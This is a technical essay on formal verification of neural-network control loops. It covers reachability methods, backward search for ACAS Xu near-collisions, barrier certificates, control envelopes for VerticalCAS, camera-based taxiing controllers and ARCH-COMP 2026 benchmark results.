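Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) warned in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that the obvious approach of simply combining an existing tool that bounds the network's output with one that predicts the plant's behavior "suffers from severe overestimation errors".

The cart from the first section, where x′ = x + u and u = −x/2, shows where the errors come from. If x starts in [−1, 1], its next value must lie in [−0.5, 0.5]. A tool that receives separate intervals for x and u must also allow for x = 1 with u = 0.5, which never occurs, so it computes [−1.5, 1.5] instead.

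The remedy is to bound the command by a formula in x instead of by two numbers. Ehlers's triangles give such a formula. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between x and (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) lies between −x and (1 − x)/2. The command therefore satisfies

−0.75x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.75x + 0.25.

Adding x to every part gives

0.25x − 0.25 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.25x + 0.25,

which lies between −0.5 and 0.5 for every x in the interval, exactly the true set. Taken alone, the lines allow commands as large as 1, twice the real maximum. They still give a much better prediction than the exact interval for u because they record which command goes with which state.

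Cutting the starting set into small pieces also helps, provided that each piece is combined only with its own commands. With 20 pieces, the last one runs from 0.9 to 1 and its commands run from −0.5 to −0.45, so the next state lies between 0.4 and 0.55. Plain intervals then give [−0.55, 0.55] for the whole set.

Xiang and Johnson divided the network's inputs in this way to bound its outputs. In their example, however, they pooled the commands from all the pieces before adding them to the full set of states. For the cart, that procedure would give [−1.5, 1.5] however small the pieces were. Their plant had two state variables and settled even without control, so the extra width tended to fade instead of building up. The network had five hidden nodes with random weights, and they showed that the loop avoided one box of unsafe states for ten steps.

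### Following the states forwards

Ivanov and colleagues kept the link by turning the network into something that a tool for physical systems could analyse. Such tools work with hybrid systems, which follow one set of differential equations for a while and then jump to another. Each set of equations is called a mode. The logistic function fits this scheme because it solves a simple differential equation. If z is the sum entering a node, then g(t) = σ(tz) obeys

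dg/dt = z g(1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5,

and at t = 1 it equals σ(z), the node's output. For z = 2, g rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Each hidden layer becomes a mode that runs for one unit of artificial time. A jump then calculates the next layer's sums and resets every g to 0.5. After the last layer, the command goes to the plant, which has modes of its own.

Ivanov and colleagues analysed the combined system with Flow\*, a program that describes sets of states by Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error. If the cart's controller is u = −0.5 tanh(x), for example, then on [−1, 1]

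u = −0.5x + x³/6 + e, with |e| ≤ 0.048.

The state and the command are polynomials in the same variable, so the −0.5x in the command cancels half of the x in the state. The next state is therefore x′ = 0.5x + x³/6 + e, which puts the cart within 0.72 metres of the mark. The true limit is 0.62 metres, and plain intervals, which miss the cancellation, would give 1.38 metres.

The first test was Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning problem. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill on its right, so it must first back up the hill on its left to gain speed. Reaching the top earns 100 points, and each step subtracts 0.1u², where u is the control input, between −1 and 1. The network controlling the car had two hidden layers of 16 nodes. A controller normally counts as successful if it averages at least 90 points over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues instead wanted a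 proof that their network scores at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

They divided this range into 13 parts and proved the claim for 12, taking 8 to 24 minutes for each. For ten of the parts, they also proved that the car needs at most 100 steps. This guarantees the target score, because 100 steps can reduce the score by at most 10 points. The proof failed for positions between −0.6 and −0.59, and a run from −0.6 scored only 88. A controller can evidently pass the usual test, which is based on the average score, and still miss the target score from some starting positions.

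The second test was a quadrotor with six state variables, whose network imitated a controller that needed more computation. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the quadrotor would stay within 0.32 metres of its planned path, which was close enough to miss every obstacle. They had to split the square of starting positions, only 10 centimetres wide, into 16 parts, and the proofs took 7.5 hours in total.

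Other tools keep the link with different descriptions of a set. A star set consists of all states

x = c + Vα, where Cα ≤ d.

The variables α record how the control input depends on the state. For the cart, let x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. Splitting on the two ReLUs gives u = −α/2 on both sides, so x′ = α/2 and the new set is exact. Bak and Tran note that star sets can give the exact reachable set whenever the plant is linear and the network uses ReLUs, but that this takes a lot of computation for large starting sets. Each split can double the number of sets. In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, Tran and Xiang (2020) say that star sets help the verification toolbox NNV scale better than earlier tools that used general polyhedra.

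Polynomial zonotopes can represent non-convex sets of states, which star sets cannot because they are always convex. They describe the state as a polynomial in variables that each lie between −1 and 1. For instance, the points (α, α²) form a curve, and any star set containing that curve must also contain the region between it and the line joining its ends. Polynomial zonotopes are therefore useful when a nonlinear plant bends a straight-sided set of states into a curved one.

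### The collisions that the 2017 properties missed

By 2022 several tools had traced the ACAS Xu networks and the aircraft forwards in time together, but only from small sets of starting states. Real encounters can begin at any angle and at a wide range of speeds, so Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions.

They assumed, in the system's favour, that its sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Noise or a slow pilot therefore could not explain a failure. Their one change to the system was to round the state before the networks received it, at first to 500 feet for positions, 100 feet per second for speeds and 1.5 degrees for headings. With rounding, a network receives only finitely many different inputs, so a computer can run it on each one instead of reasoning about its layers.

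The search then works as follows:

1. Divide all the near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same height, into pieces. There were 1,267,200.
2. For each piece and each advisory, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The calculation is exact because the aircraft's motion is linear while an advisory stays the same.
3. Run the networks on the rounded states in that earlier set, and keep only the states where they really give that advisory.
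4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range.

A chain that gets out of range is a path from normal flight to a near-collision. The path may exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft then missed each other, they halved the size of the rounding steps and searched again. They proved that this process eventually either finds a collision in the original system or shows that the rounded one is safe.

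It usually found a near-collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but it cannot get out of the way in time. In a more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder in a tail chase, and the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

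Random simulation found some of these failures, but rarely. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters. Near-collisions occurred in about one in 88,000 encounters when both aircraft stayed at the same height, and in about one in 21 million when the height difference was shrinking. The simulations found failures only with slow aircraft, flying at up to 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964.

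These collisions don't contradict the properties that Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, since none of those properties requires the aircraft to stay apart. Property 3, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when a nearby intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In the tail chase, the network outputs a turn command, and the turn causes the near-collision. The earlier simulations can also be right because, as Bak and Tran point out, a system can reduce the total number of collisions and still cause a few that would not otherwise have happened.

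Whether compressing the table into networks caused the failures is less certain, because Bak and Tran do not describe running the same encounters with the original look-up table. The first failure may come from the limited range of the whole system, since they suggest extending that range to fix it. The jump in the intruder's direction is more clearly a problem for a network, whose output normally varies smoothly with its inputs.

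Bak and Tran also proved a narrow safety result. If the aircraft flies between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system never has a near-collision at the one-second intervals they checked. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It would apply to a real system only if engineers built the rounding into that system. Bak and Tran think this could make certification easier, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large look-up table. The network would still take up far less memory than the original table.

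### Certificates for unlimited time

A forward search covers a fixed number of steps, but a car's cruise control has to be safe on a trip of any length. A barrier certificate can prove this. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state,
B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,
if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(h(x, f(x))) ≤ 0.

Under the third condition, no step of the loop takes B from the safe side to the unsafe side, so a run that starts on the safe side stays there forever.

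For the cart, suppose that every position more than 1.2 metres from the mark is unsafe. The function

B(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1

equals |x| − 1, so it is at most zero on the starting interval and positive at every unsafe position. If |x| ≤ 1, the next position is at most 0.5 metres from the mark, so the third condition holds too. It would hold even if gusts pushed the cart by up to half a metre at every step.

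This B is itself a ReLU network with two hidden nodes. One can join it to the controller and the plant and query a network verifier for an x with B(x) ≤ 0 and B(x + f(x)) > 0. No such x exists, and that single query covers all future time. Lyapunov functions, which prove stability in a similar way, can also be networks. Researchers usually train the certificate on sample states and then use a solver to check it everywhere. The training needs no guarantee, because a bad certificate fails the check. But a failed check does not mean the loop is unsafe, since a different certificate might pass.

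Such certificates are hard to check because the plant's equations usually make the query nonlinear, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reviewed work on them and found that nobody had verified one in continuous time for anything beyond simple linear controllers. Related methods with unlimited time horizons had not gone beyond 30 nodes in similar settings.

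Solvers have since become more capable, and two VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks, *cersyve* and the quadrotor, include problems of this kind. The quadrotor benchmark avoids the nonlinear equations by using a second network to model the aircraft's dynamics. A proof applies to the real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the error of that second network.

### Reusing a proof about the plant

Teuber and colleagues wanted to avoid searching for a certificate, so they used control envelopes. A control envelope is a rule that lists which commands are safe in each state, and control engineers have already worked out such rules by hand for many plants. Mathematicians can prove an envelope safe for all time in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations. If a network always chooses a command inside the envelope, the proof also covers the network.

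Cruise control makes a good example, here in simplified form. A car is p metres behind another and closing in at v metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the controller picks a new acceleration a every 0.1 seconds. Full braking closes a further v²/10 metres before the gap stops shrinking. While the car is closing in, the envelope allows an acceleration if the gap will still exceed that distance at the next decision:

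p − 0.1v − 0.005a > (v + 0.1a)²/10.

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 12 metres, the car may hold its speed, because the gap will shrink to 11 metres and braking needs 10. At a gap of 10.5 metres, it may not hold its speed, because only 9.5 metres would remain. Full braking is still allowed, because it leaves 9.525 metres and braking then needs only 9.025.

The network must satisfy this inequality for every p and v with p > v²/10. This is an input-output property, so the verifier no longer has to compute the car's motion over time. The property comes from a proof about the plant, so unlike the ten aircraft properties of 2017, it implies that the complete loop is safe.

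The squares in the inequality are again a problem for ordinary network verifiers. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm, Mosaic, encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. If the verifier returns a counterexample, Mosaic uses an SMT solver to check the original curved condition in the surrounding region where every ReLU keeps its state. The network is linear there, so the solver needs only the few input variables. This check makes the method complete as well as sound. Mosaic also generates far fewer queries than a simple rewriting of the conditions, which could have produced up to 39 trillion on the aircraft networks, compared with Mosaic's 19,000.

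Those networks belong to VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. Each has six hidden layers of 45 nodes, and a different one runs depending on the previous advisory. Earlier researchers had proved an envelope for such systems. Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks for intruders in level flight, with height differences of up to 8,000 feet:

| Previous advisory | Networks | Result | Hours per network |
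|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb, or do not descend | 2 | safe for all time | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Any order to climb or descend | 6 | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 |

For the six unsafe networks, they listed every input region that produces a forbidden advisory and found between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. In one encounter, the aircraft has already been advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

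The two positive results don't cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and the same networks failed in some encounters where the intruder was climbing or descending. The method also depends on a good envelope. If the envelope is stricter than necessary, a network can leave it without being dangerous, so someone has to check whether a counterexample is a real danger, as Teuber and colleagues did for the reversed climb.

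They also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well in trials but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts. The trials drew the wind at random, so they rarely produced these gusts.

### Controllers that see through a camera

All of these methods require a description of the network's input in each state. This is simple for a controller that reads positions and speeds. TaxiNet, a network developed at Boeing, instead uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A simple rule turns these estimates into a steering command. No formula gives the camera image for a given position, so the methods lack a description of one part of the control loop.

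In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to generate plausible runway images from an aircraft's position and heading. They joined this generator to a taxiing controller to form a single network with only a few inputs, which existing tools could analyse. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to a wet runway or the shadow of a building if the generator never produces them.

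The lost link was a problem here too, because the earlier analysis bounded the steering command before computing the aircraft's motion, much as the two-tool approach does with the cart. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling*, joined the generator, the controller and the aircraft's dynamics into one network, then chained several copies to cover several steps. The reachable set the earlier method converged to was 175% larger than theirs. They also analysed an emergency braking system with much larger images, for which the earlier method could not prove any state safe.

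### What the tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with the linear bounds of alpha-beta-CROWN, JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

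| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 s | proved |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | proved |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | proved by three tools |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | one controller proved, one refuted |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | refuted |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | proved |
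| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved by two tools |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | proved |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | proved or refuted, depending on the initial climb rate |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 10 s | proved only for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unsolved |

The tools have become much faster on the cruise control benchmark. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported an average time of 305 seconds in 2019. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took between 0.5 and 3.2 seconds, although on a different computer.

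The networks are still small. None has more than 1,000 nodes or five hidden layers, while VNN-COMP includes far larger ones. The starting sets are often small too. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the initial height difference varies by only four feet, compared with the 16,000-foot range that Teuber and colleagues covered with no time limit. On the quadrotor, JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the starting set to a hundredth of its width in each of six directions. CROWN-Reach verified the full set by cutting it into 1,024 parts, which took almost an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds.

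The cart and pole are difficult to verify because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds. Ten seconds therefore take 500 steps, and each step adds a little overestimation. CORA used a starting set with 40% of the original width in each of the four dimensions, and so less than 3% of the original volume. This is still a large advance on 2015, when Scheibler and colleagues managed ten steps of their harder cart-and-pole problem.

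In the docking benchmark, the permitted speed depends on the distance between the two spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the proof to this nonlinear requirement, but the starting set probably contributes. When the spacecraft start as close together as the set allows, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the initial speed can be as high as 0.396, so overestimating the speed by 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach proved the requirement after the range of initial speeds was halved.

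How engineers train a controller can matter as much as the choice of verification tool. The navigation benchmark has two networks of the same size, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of states so that small uncertainties have less effect. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

The result also depends on how the loop is modeled. In most of the benchmarks, the network reads the state at intervals and holds its command until the next reading. The immrax tool instead models the command as changing continuously. Under that model, the single pendulum's controller misses its target, while the other three tools proved that the version with intervals succeeds. Both results can be correct, but the designers would run the controller at intervals.

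Progress on these benchmarks has slowed. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) recorded better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to ten times. In 2026 the tools proved and refuted essentially the same benchmarks as in 2025. The main change was a faster JuliaReach, which cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.
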